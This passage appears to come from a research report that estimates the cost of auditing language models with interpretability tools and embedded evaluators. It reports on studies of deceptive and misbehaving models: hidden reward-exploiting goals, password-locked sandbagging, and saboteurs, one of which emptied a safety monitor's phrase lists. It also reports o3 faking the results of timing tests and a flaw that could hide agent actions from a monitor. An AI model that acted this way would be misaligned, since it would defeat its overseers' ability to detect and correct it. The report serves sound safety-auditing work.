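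Each description is about 500 tokens long. Producing one takes about 500 times as much compute as the audited model uses to process a token, and 160 times as much as scoring the activation with a 16-million-feature SAE. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript from DeepSeek-V3 would cost only about 60 cents in compute at the price used here, though generating text usually uses hardware much less efficiently than training does. A person or a model would then have to read five million tokens of descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of anything longer.

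They often described only a sample of tokens instead. To look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test, they described the activations at 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned being evaluated. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding transcripts this way, and more than 5% of transcripts in each of 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. But on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model wrote that it suspected a test, apparently because few of the sampled tokens were near those remarks.

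An NLA can also help when auditors don't know what to ask. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

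The team also used an NLA on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted goal of exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers during training. Automated investigators with an NLA could find this goal without seeing the training data, while SAEs trained on the same general text did not reliably help. However, descriptions from an NLA trained on a later layer included individual symptoms but not the underlying goal, so auditors may have to pay for NLAs at several layers.

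### A lens for words the model could say

A cheaper method needs no second language model. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later. Their Jacobian lens measures how small changes to the activation h at layer l affect the final layer's activations. Averaging these effects over many texts gives a grid of numbers J for each layer, and the lens then scores every token in the vocabulary:

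scores = W_U norm(J h)

Here norm rescales the result, and W_U is the grid of weights the model uses to turn its last activation into a prediction. The highest-scoring tokens serve as a description. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and the lens showed "orange" as the model copied.

The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness in which information becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters a shared workspace. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the representations found by their lens have a similar function, but take no position on whether the model has experiences. These representations affect what the model does, which makes the finding useful for an audit. The researchers split the direction for a concept into a part that the lens could read, which held only 6 to 7% of the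 variance, and a remainder. Swapping the readable part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

Fitting the lens takes one backward pass per text for each number in the activation, which is 7,168 passes per text for DeepSeek-V3. Each pass covers all layers at once. With 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, as in the paper, this takes about 6.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and costs about $110. A lens fitted on only ten texts still did better than the two older lenses in the comparison, and fitting it would cost about a dollar.

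Real costs are higher. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* records a fit for Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines with a similar number of layers. Fitting the lens on 250 texts took 18.6 hours on 16 H200s, or about $600, which implies $2,400 for 1,000 texts. Hobbyists can use the method on smaller models. *jspace lenses* offers lenses for five open models with up to 27 billion parameters, each fitted on 75 to 100 texts, and a recipe for consumer GPUs.

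Once the lens exists, scoring the whole vocabulary at one layer of DeepSeek-V3 adds about 2% to the compute for a token, assuming 100,000 vocabulary entries. Doing this at all 61 layers more than doubles the compute. To watch for a single word, auditors can use the lens's direction for that word as a linear probe, which needs no labels.

In two models trained to misbehave, the lens showed words such as "reward" and "bias", or "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", and suppressing these representations could bring out bad behaviour that otherwise stayed hidden.

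The standard lens works only for concepts that fit in a single token, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer phrases. Its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, notes that the lens can also miss anything the model represents in a form it isn't ready to put into words. A feature dictionary doesn't have that restriction.

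### Invented details and recovered text

The activation oracles did much worse outside the tests with planted secrets. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tried the published Qwen oracles on ordinary reasoning and found 49.4% of the answers too vague to be useful. Others were specific but wrong. For example, while the audited model worked on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle answered that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

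Even a correct answer may not come from anything hidden in the activations. The oracle is trained mostly to predict nearby tokens, so it can recover the text around an activation and paraphrase it, which a language model could also do by reading the transcript. To test for this, Jakkli and colleagues compared cases in which the audited model had just processed the same words, but the puzzle it had been given was either complete or missing information. The oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases. When they asked it what answer the model was about to give to an arithmetic problem, it kept giving the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12.

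An oracle may also answer from its own knowledge rather than from the activations. On topics that Qwen models avoid for political reasons, the oracle did as well or better without activations. Auditors can run this control on any question with one more query.

Planted secrets may be unusually easy to read. The oracle was good at detecting a concept that Jakkli and colleagues had added faintly to every activation, and fine-tuning a model to keep a secret may leave a similar trace. That would explain why oracles do better on planted secrets than on ordinary reasoning. The negative results are also limited, because some of the tests were small and the probe that beat the oracle at detecting flattery was scored on its own training data. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports modest but significant improvements from training on the audited model's own outputs and on questions that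 nearby text can't answer.

NLAs invent details as well. Given a text about Korean historical records, one named a source that the text never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

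All of these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. An NLA's claims about what the model suspects or intends can't be checked that way, so the researchers used other means, such as changing the prompt, tracing an attribution graph or searching the training data.

### Searching stored activations without training

Auditors may be able to get some of what these trained tools find without training anything. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) stored 26 million activations from one layer of a Gemma 2 model, each with the text around it. An agent based on GPT-4o mini takes a new activation, finds the most similar stored ones and reads their texts. If many of the texts are about music, for example, the agent averages their activations to get a direction for music, subtracts that direction from the original activation and searches again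 with what is left. The result is a list of concepts, each with a direction that auditors can test as a linear probe.

Collecting 26 million activations from DeepSeek-V3 would cost about $3. They would take up about 370 gigabytes per layer, which would cost $7 a month to store at the price used earlier. The agent's fees are harder to estimate, but an agent using the same model to label SAE features cost about $0.006 per feature, so one search might cost around a cent.

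The agent found more of the main concepts in Wikipedia passages and summaries of bills than an SAE or an activation oracle did, with coverage scores 1.6 to 1.9 times as high. Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that trained tools don't yet reveal much beyond what a search of their training data would. But a method can score well on this test by recovering what a passage is about, a weakness Jakkli and colleagues also found in tests of oracles. The scores are therefore little evidence about whether the agent would find a hidden aim. The paper also reports that the agent did better than the trained tools on planted secrets, which is more relevant to an audit.

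The search can find only concepts that occur in the stored texts. The first database contained so few legal documents that the agent did badly on the bills, and the researchers had to add more. Adding documents is much cheaper than retraining an SAE, but somebody has to notice first that they are missing. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would probably be missing from a database of 26 million.

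### What auditors pay for once and what they pay for each time

The table compares these tools with an SAE for DeepSeek-V3. The lower training costs assume efficient code, and the costs per use cover only compute and the search agent's fees.

| Tool | Cost per model | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with 16 million features, one layer | $15,000 to $88,000, plus $3,200 for one-shot labels | Almost nothing |
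| Activation oracle | $90 to $1,700 | $0.00001 per question |
| NLA, one layer | $1,600 to $29,000, plus the first training stage | $0.00006 per activation |
| Jacobian lens, all layers | $110 to $2,400 | Almost nothing |
| Retrieval agent, one layer | $3, plus $7 a month | Perhaps $0.01 per search |

Auditors can reuse an oracle's questions and an NLA's training texts for a different model, but they have to retrain each tool. They may not need to retrain for a new version of the same model. The NLAs seemed to transfer well between versions, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not study this carefully.

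Auditors pay most of the cost of an SAE before they start using it. The newer tools cost less to set up but more to use. At these prices, an NLA would cost as much as the SAE only after auditors had used it to describe about a billion activations.

Including people's time changes the cost comparison. If a specialist paid $100 an hour spends ten minutes testing a description, the test costs about $17, nearly 300,000 times as much as the compute that produced the description. Testing 100 descriptions costs as much as the higher estimate for training an oracle. Once auditors have checked an SAE label, they can reuse it on every later text, whereas an oracle or an NLA writes a new description each time, which may contain new errors.

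## Paying for investigators' time

An attribution graph for a short prompt costs less than a dollar to compute, but a researcher needs hours to read it. At $100 an hour, the rate this report uses for specialists, what DeepSeek spent on pretraining its model would pay for about 53,000 hours, or roughly 30 years of one person's work. A team that spends several months inside an AI company can use a noticeable share of those hours.

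### Hours per circuit

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that understanding the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published at the same time, reports that attribution graphs gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

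If "a few hours" means three and failed attempts take as long as successful ones, researchers spend 12 hours, or $1,200, for each prompt they understand. Studying 100 prompts would cost $30,000, and researchers would understand 25 of them. The true cost could be lower, because researchers may give up early on a hopeless graph and tools have probably improved since 2025. It could also be higher in an audit, where investigators can't choose convenient prompts.

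Reading takes so long because even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Ameisen and colleagues built an interactive viewer for following paths through them. In one example, a model had to finish the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and wrote "DAG". The simplified graph has three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that promote the word's first letter in the right position and ends at features for saying "DAG". "National" had almost no influence on the answer. The researchers suspect it mainly affects where the model directs its attention, which the graph doesn't explain.

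### What people find in auditing games

Auditing games give some idea of what investigators achieve with their time. In one, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide this aim. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

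Another game concerned sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team built models that did worse unless the prompt included a password. To show that it still had the ability it was hiding, each model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task. The red team could also submit harmless models designed to look suspicious, so investigators couldn't do well by accusing every model. Sheshadri and colleagues report that access to the models' text alone was not enough to identify the sandbaggers. That is a reason to give investigators more access, though it doesn't show that looking inside would have been enough.

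Anthropic has also tested a light version of its own pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent called Petri generated about 2,100 test transcripts from about 700 scenarios. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge the five models.

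He got all five right. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the harmless models. In one transcript, a saboteur had to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing, and it stopped the crashes by emptying the monitor's lists of suspicious phrases.

Without Bowman, the agent would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always scored each transcript correctly, but it lost the evidence when summarising thousands of them, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning or bizarre behaviour. At the rate used here, $100 an hour, his two hours would cost $200. Reading all 2,100 transcripts at three minutes each would take 105 hours and cost $10,500.

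These saboteurs were easy to catch in some ways. They had not been trained to hide what they did, and one of them wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. They also misbehaved on some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice. But even the harmless versions behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, so the saboteurs stood out less. A model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could take far longer than two hours to expose. The evidence in this game was also behavioural, so reading features and graphs would take additional hours.

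### Handing the investigation to agents

Anthropic began building auditing agents partly because its audits took so much of its researchers' time. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe three of these agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. One of them, the investigator agent, chats with a model, searches its training data and uses interpretability tools. The researchers gave it the same game that the four human teams had played, and it found the hidden aim in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It tended to stick to its early hypotheses. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel runs, the success rate rose to 42%.

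Adding runs helps less than you would expect from the success rate of a single run. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, ten runs would include at least one correct answer 75% of the time. The actual combined rate is lower, which suggests that the runs often make the same mistakes, or that the agent combining them doesn't always recognise the right answer.

The other two agents have narrower jobs. One writes tests for a behaviour a researcher names, and its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The other looks for any worrying behaviour by holding hundreds of conversations in parallel. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

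Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to their investigator agent's success. But they developed the agent on the same game they used to test it, so its success rate may not carry over to other models.

### Good tools that agents use badly

*AuditBench* covers many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every version not to confess, either by having it imitate evasive answers or by using a stricter method that also penalised confessions.

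An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. In each run, it wrote 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of chats in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
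| Batches of answers whose opening words are fixed in advance | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri | 30.9% |
| Adding an "honesty" direction to the activations | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools needs access to activations. Each has a second model write 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than chat alone. The agent never asked the audited model to continue raw text in two thirds of the runs where it could have.

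Interpretability tools helped with only some models. For models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, adding one of five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When this training was stricter, the tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The agent did worst on models that had learned from example conversations and then had the stricter training, succeeding in only 22.2% of runs on average. For these models, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

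Sheshadri and colleagues call the main problem a tool-to-agent gap, because a tool can reveal good evidence without the agent using it well. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. An SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The "honesty" direction made models claim faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these leads.

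An SAE did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with the SAE, compared with 1 with chat alone. But it succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with batches of answers whose openings were fixed. This last method again requires no access to the model's internals.

These results are probably a poor guide to what a specialist could do with the same tools. The agent was small, and it had SAE and oracle readings from only 50 fixed prompts at one layer. A person who saw features for programming competitions might well have tested for cheating. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than real ones, as planted secrets seemed to be for activation oracles.

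Running an agent costs much less than paying a specialist to check its results. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, the 25,000 tokens an agent writes in a run cost about 13 cents. If the tokens it reads cost ten times that amount, the run costs about $1.40 in total, and all 11,648 runs in the study would cost around $16,000. A specialist who spends ten minutes testing each of the ten guesses from one run costs $167, and often none of the guesses is right.

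Preparing the tools also takes researchers' time. The raw output of the SAE and the oracle was too long and noisy for the agent, so Sheshadri and colleagues had to develop several stages of filtering by trial and error. An audit with similar agents would need someone to do this work, though more capable agents may need less filtering.

### Investigations before a release

Anthropic has used these methods on models it was about to release. Its agent for open-ended searches found behaviours that the company then described in the Claude 4 system card, the report it published with the model. They included a "spiritual bliss" state that the model's conversations could drift into. The inquiry into Claude Opus 4.6's unexpected answers in Russian is a favourable case for interpretability because it started from a visible fault and ended with a fault that could be corrected.

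Outside testers have mostly tested models' behaviour. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 before its release in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI model to date* (2025). METR found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1 to 2% of test cases. In one, o3 replaced the functions that measured its program's speed so that they reported extremely short times.

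Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Meta's Muse Spark in 2026. Its list of assessments, *Scheming research*, describes what it tested and found but doesn't say how many staff or hours the work took, so it's hard to judge what a comparable assessment would cost.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators have begun to work inside AI companies, where they can examine much more than a finished model. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a trial between 21 July and 11 August 2026. If both worked eight hours every weekday, they spent 256 hours in total, which would cost about $26,000 at $100 an hour. They examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the system, according to The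 Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026). OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a summary was made public.

The visitors had to use OpenAI's devices, which never left the building, and someone accompanied them on site. If each visitor needs a full-time escort, the staff time for an audit doubles.

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms at length in his newsletter:

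- Apollo Research will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it inside the company, and whether their reasoning would give them away.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed.
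- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. A second assessment of about eight weeks is planned for early 2027.
- Goodfire will send interpretability researchers to study what happens inside models during training.

Goodfire's work is the closest of the four to an interpretability audit. Its researchers will use signals from inside the model to look for known risks and unexpected behaviour that ordinary monitoring might miss. But *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (ITPro, 2026) notes that the "primary audience" for the findings is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which could still make the models safer but gives outsiders less assurance than an independent report would.

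### Six people for four months

Apollo's assessment is a useful basis for an estimate because its team size and duration are public. Six people working full-time for four months provide two person-years of work, or 3,600 hours at 1,800 working hours a year.

The total depends on what each investigator costs per year, including taxes, equipment and office space. At $100 an hour, one investigator costs $180,000 a year. Experienced AI researchers can earn much more, so $500,000 is a reasonable upper figure for this example.

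| Cost of one person-year | Cost of the team | Share of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining cost | Share of Grok 4's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $180,000 | $360,000 | 7% | 0.07% |
| $300,000 | $600,000 | 11% | 0.12% |
| $500,000 | $1 million | 19% | 0.20% |

These salaries are assumptions, and the table excludes compute and the time of OpenAI's employees. If the same team spent all its time reading attribution graphs, at three hours per prompt, it could study 1,200 prompts and might understand about 300 of them. That could be plenty for investigating one suspicious behaviour, but it would be a tiny sample of what a widely used model does.

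### Disputes over access

Restricted access can make an audit slower and less thorough. Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but critics say the November agreements fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what investigators are missing.

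Apollo can talk freely only to OpenAI employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The publication terms also create work. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, so a fact an employee could explain in five minutes might take days to document. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but it can't ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. METR and Redwood had weaker terms in the summer trial and couldn't disclose such cuts on their own authority.

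Employees may also hesitate to help. OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October. One of them, Tomek Korbak, wrote that the company had told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* (2026) reports both accounts without deciding between them. Either way, colleagues now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an outside investigator.

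### Who pays the investigators

Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture for its first such partnership. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). At the salaries assumed above, $2 billion would pay for 800 to 2,200 people for the five years, though some of the money will presumably go on other things. Accenture's team will test models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards, with access comparable to an employee's. The announcement doesn't specify how much of this work will involve interpretability.

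Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, which raises the question of how independent the evaluators can be. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* (2026), Accenture already had a partnership to deploy AI for clients, under which 30,000 of its people were to be trained on Claude, and it expected its business with AI companies such as Anthropic to more than double in a year. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter arguing that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine and that no payment should depend on the findings.

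Goodfire has commercial ties to the companies too. Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025, and OpenAI discussed buying it for more than $5 billion in 2026, according to a report in The Information that the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) summarises. Goodfire's managers reportedly preferred to stay independent and sell their technology to several AI developers. Staying independent means that no company Goodfire might audit owns it, but it still needs those companies as customers.

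METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and would use its own funds for any work at Anthropic. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* (2026) reports these objections and Anthropic's view that the money should eventually come from governments or a shared pool. Until then, evaluators who refuse the companies' money can do only as much auditing as their other funding covers.

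## Adding up the cost of one audit

An audit of DeepSeek-V3 could cost about $640,000, $2.9 million or $38 million, depending on how much of the model the auditors examine. By comparison, pretraining the model cost $5.3 million. The $640,000 would go mostly to salaries, and the $38 million mostly to computing and labelling fees.

### Prices for computing and people

All the compute figures so far assume $2 per GPU-hour, the rate in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. That rate is now somewhat low. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that a one-year contract for an Nvidia H100 rose from $1.70 per hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals was at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Auditors who need GPUs at short notice pay more. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock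 Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price to $4.50 in October.

The budgets below keep the $2 rate so they can be compared with DeepSeek's figures. A higher rate would raise the computing costs of the audit and of pretraining by the same proportion, but salaries would make up a smaller share of the audit's total cost.

The salary estimate here is $500,000 per person-year, or about $280 an hour. That is nearly three times the $100 an hour used for specialists so far, but it is closer to what frontier developers pay. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Scientist, Interpretability* offered a base salary of $315,000 to $560,000, plus equity and benefits. Anthropic later reposted the job with a range of $350,000 to $850,000. A non-profit or a public institute would probably pay much less.

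### Three budgets

The targeted audit uses 20 linear probes and starts its investigations from suspicious behaviour. A language model labels 10,000 texts for each probe, and specialists label another 500 per probe. Agents carry out 1,000 short investigations, and three people spend four months following up on the agents' findings.

The circuit audit adds an SAE with 16 million features on one layer and a CLT with 30 million features. Agents label only the 10,000 features that seem relevant to suspicious transcripts, and specialists check each label. Six investigators work for four months, as Apollo Research's team did at OpenAI, and two engineers spend six months building the tools.

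The full inventory has an SAE of the same size on each of the 61 layers and a CLT with 100 million features. A language model describes each of the nearly 1.1 billion features and tests the description on 200 examples. Twenty investigators and eight engineers work for six months.

The team sizes are assumptions. The other figures come from the costs worked out for each tool, using ordinary code.

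| Cost in thousands of dollars | Targeted audit | Circuit audit | Full inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes, test runs and agents | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Collecting activations for the dictionaries | 0 | 5 | 22 |
| Training SAEs | 0 | 88 | 5,370 |
| Training the CLT | 0 | 1,060 | 11,010 |
| Language-model fees for labelling features | 0 | 4 | 14,000 |
| Specialists' labels and checks | 139 | 278 | 278 |
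| Engineers | 0 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Investigators | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Total | 640 | 2,940 | 37,700 |
| Person-years | 1.3 | 3.6 | 14.6 |
| Compute (FLOP), without the labelling models | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Compute compared with pretraining | 0.003% | 22% | 3.1 times |
| Total cost compared with pretraining | 12% | 55% | 7.1 times |

The targeted audit uses very few FLOP, but it costs an eighth as much as pretraining because nearly all of the money goes to paying people. It would cost about $230,000 at $180,000 per person-year, and about $1.1 million at $850,000 per person-year.

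In the circuit audit, the CLT is the largest single cost, slightly more than the investigators, but people account for 61% of the total. In the full inventory, labelling is the largest cost, at 37%, and people account for only 19%. The specialists check only about one label in 100,000. Checking one in 1,000 by hand would take 30 person-years and add $15 million to the cost.

Better code changes these proportions a lot. With ideal sparse kernels, the circuit audit costs $1.8 million, 97% of it for people. If the auditors also use EleutherAI's cheaper labelling pipeline, the cost of the full inventory falls to $9.5 million, and people become the largest part of that cost too.

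Worse code is at least as likely. DeepSeek got about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP out of each GPU-hour, helped by fast 8-bit arithmetic. Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that developers typically use 15 to 35% of a GPU's peak speed in pretraining. An audit team that reached 15% with 16-bit arithmetic would do less than half as much computation per GPU-hour as DeepSeek. If it also paid $2.74 per GPU-hour, the circuit audit would cost $5.5 million and the full inventory $74 million.

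### What to compare the bill with

Comparing an audit's cost with that of the final training run alone makes the audit look relatively expensive, because developers spend much more on the research that leads up to that run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, plus $1.8 billion on running models for users. The $5 billion combines a reported $3 billion for training with an estimated $2 billion for research. Press reports put research at $1 billion, but OpenAI was spreading that cost over several years, so Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the figure. The reports relied on investor documents from September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year.

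Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending. Using the companies' stock market filings, they found 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because about 40% of the company's estimated training cost comes from one video model that could have cost from $5 million to $51 million.

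DeepSeek's official training run cost $5.6 million. If that was between 9.6 and 22.6% of the company's relevant spending, the total would be $25 million to $58 million. This estimate is rough at best, because the percentages cover everything a company released over about a year, while DeepSeek's figure covers one model.

Another comparison is Anthropic's total staff, which revenue figures imply is roughly 5,300 people. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the past 12 months, and the company's published figures suggest total revenue of about $35 billion for that period.

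| Yardstick | Targeted audit | Circuit audit | Full inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, $5.3 million | 12% | 55% | 710% |
| DeepSeek's possible research and development compute, $25–58 million | 1–3% | 5–12% | 65–150% |
| OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, $5 billion | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's staff, about 5,300 people (person-years only) | 0.02% | 0.07% | 0.3% |

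The last two rows understate the burden of an audit, because they compare an audit of DeepSeek-V3 with companies that train much larger models. The total number of employees is also a poor guide to how many could do this work. Even a company with thousands of staff would find it hard to spare fifteen interpretability researchers.

The spending used for comparison is also growing quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Both figures include the cost of serving customers.

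Salaries matter most when the training run is cheap. Staff for the circuit audit cost $1.8 million, which is a third of the cost of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining but only 0.4% of the estimated $490 million for Grok 4. Even a modest audit could therefore be expensive for a small developer with an efficient model, while the salaries would be a minor expense for a large developer.

### Costs that are easy to leave out

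The budgets assume that every training run works the first time, but some fail. DeepSeek never had to roll back its pretraining run to an earlier state, but few people have trained a CLT with trillions of parameters. One failed run would add $1.06 million to the circuit audit.

Experiments could cost more than failures. At the three companies Denain and Wu studied, final runs were a small part of the work on models. If the same proportion held for audit tools, experiments would add $4 million to $11 million to the circuit audit's $1.15 million of computing. Auditors can probably spend much less than that by tuning on small models and copying published settings.

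Storage is expensive only if the auditors keep the activations instead of recomputing them. The tools are much smaller. At two bytes per weight, the full inventory takes up about 75 terabytes, which costs $1,500 a month to store.

Keeping the tools ready for use costs extra. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 16 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting them for four months costs $93,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, or about $210,000 at Nebius's on-demand price. Holding the smaller CLT in GPU memory as well would take more than 170 GPUs and cost about $1 million, roughly as much as training it. The auditors can avoid most of that cost by leaving the CLT's weights on disk and loading only the features they need, as Hanna and colleagues do, but every graph then takes longer.

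Outside auditors also use the developer's staff time. If each investigator needs a full-time escort, the circuit audit takes up to two more person-years, or $1 million. Time from the developer's security and legal staff would add to that.

Training the tools also takes time. On the 2,048 GPUs that DeepSeek used, and at the same efficiency, it would take about 12 days for the circuit audit and about 170 days for the full inventory, whose CLT wouldn't fit in the cluster's memory with the usual training method. The investigators can start with probes and behavioural tests while the tools are training, but they can't read a graph until the CLT is ready.

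Delaying a model's release for an audit can cost a successful developer more than the audit itself. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $127 million a day. If a new model would have raised that by just 1%, a four-month delay would lose the company about $150 million. That is 50 times the cost of the circuit audit, although the loss is in revenue, not profit. Developers therefore have a strong reason to start auditing during training rather than after it.

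### Auditing more than one version

A developer rarely has just one model to audit. DeepSeek-V3 went through pretraining, two stages that extended it to longer texts, fine-tuning on examples, and reinforcement learning, so it alone had five versions that someone might want to examine. Companies also keep updating models after release.

Auditors can reuse their labelled texts, test scenarios, training settings and code on almost any model. They can probably also reuse an SAE or a CLT, along with most of its labels, on a new version of the same model after some further training. But they have to record new activations, reset the probes' thresholds and read new transcripts. They also have to check whether features they investigated before still do the same thing.

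If each further version needs a tenth of the original spending on tools, labelling and engineers, and half of the investigators' time, the targeted audit would cost about $270,000 per extra version, the circuit audit $700,000 and the full inventory $5.8 million. DeepSeek's post-training, which covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, took 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000. Repeating even the targeted audit after such a change would cost 27 times as much as the post-training itself.

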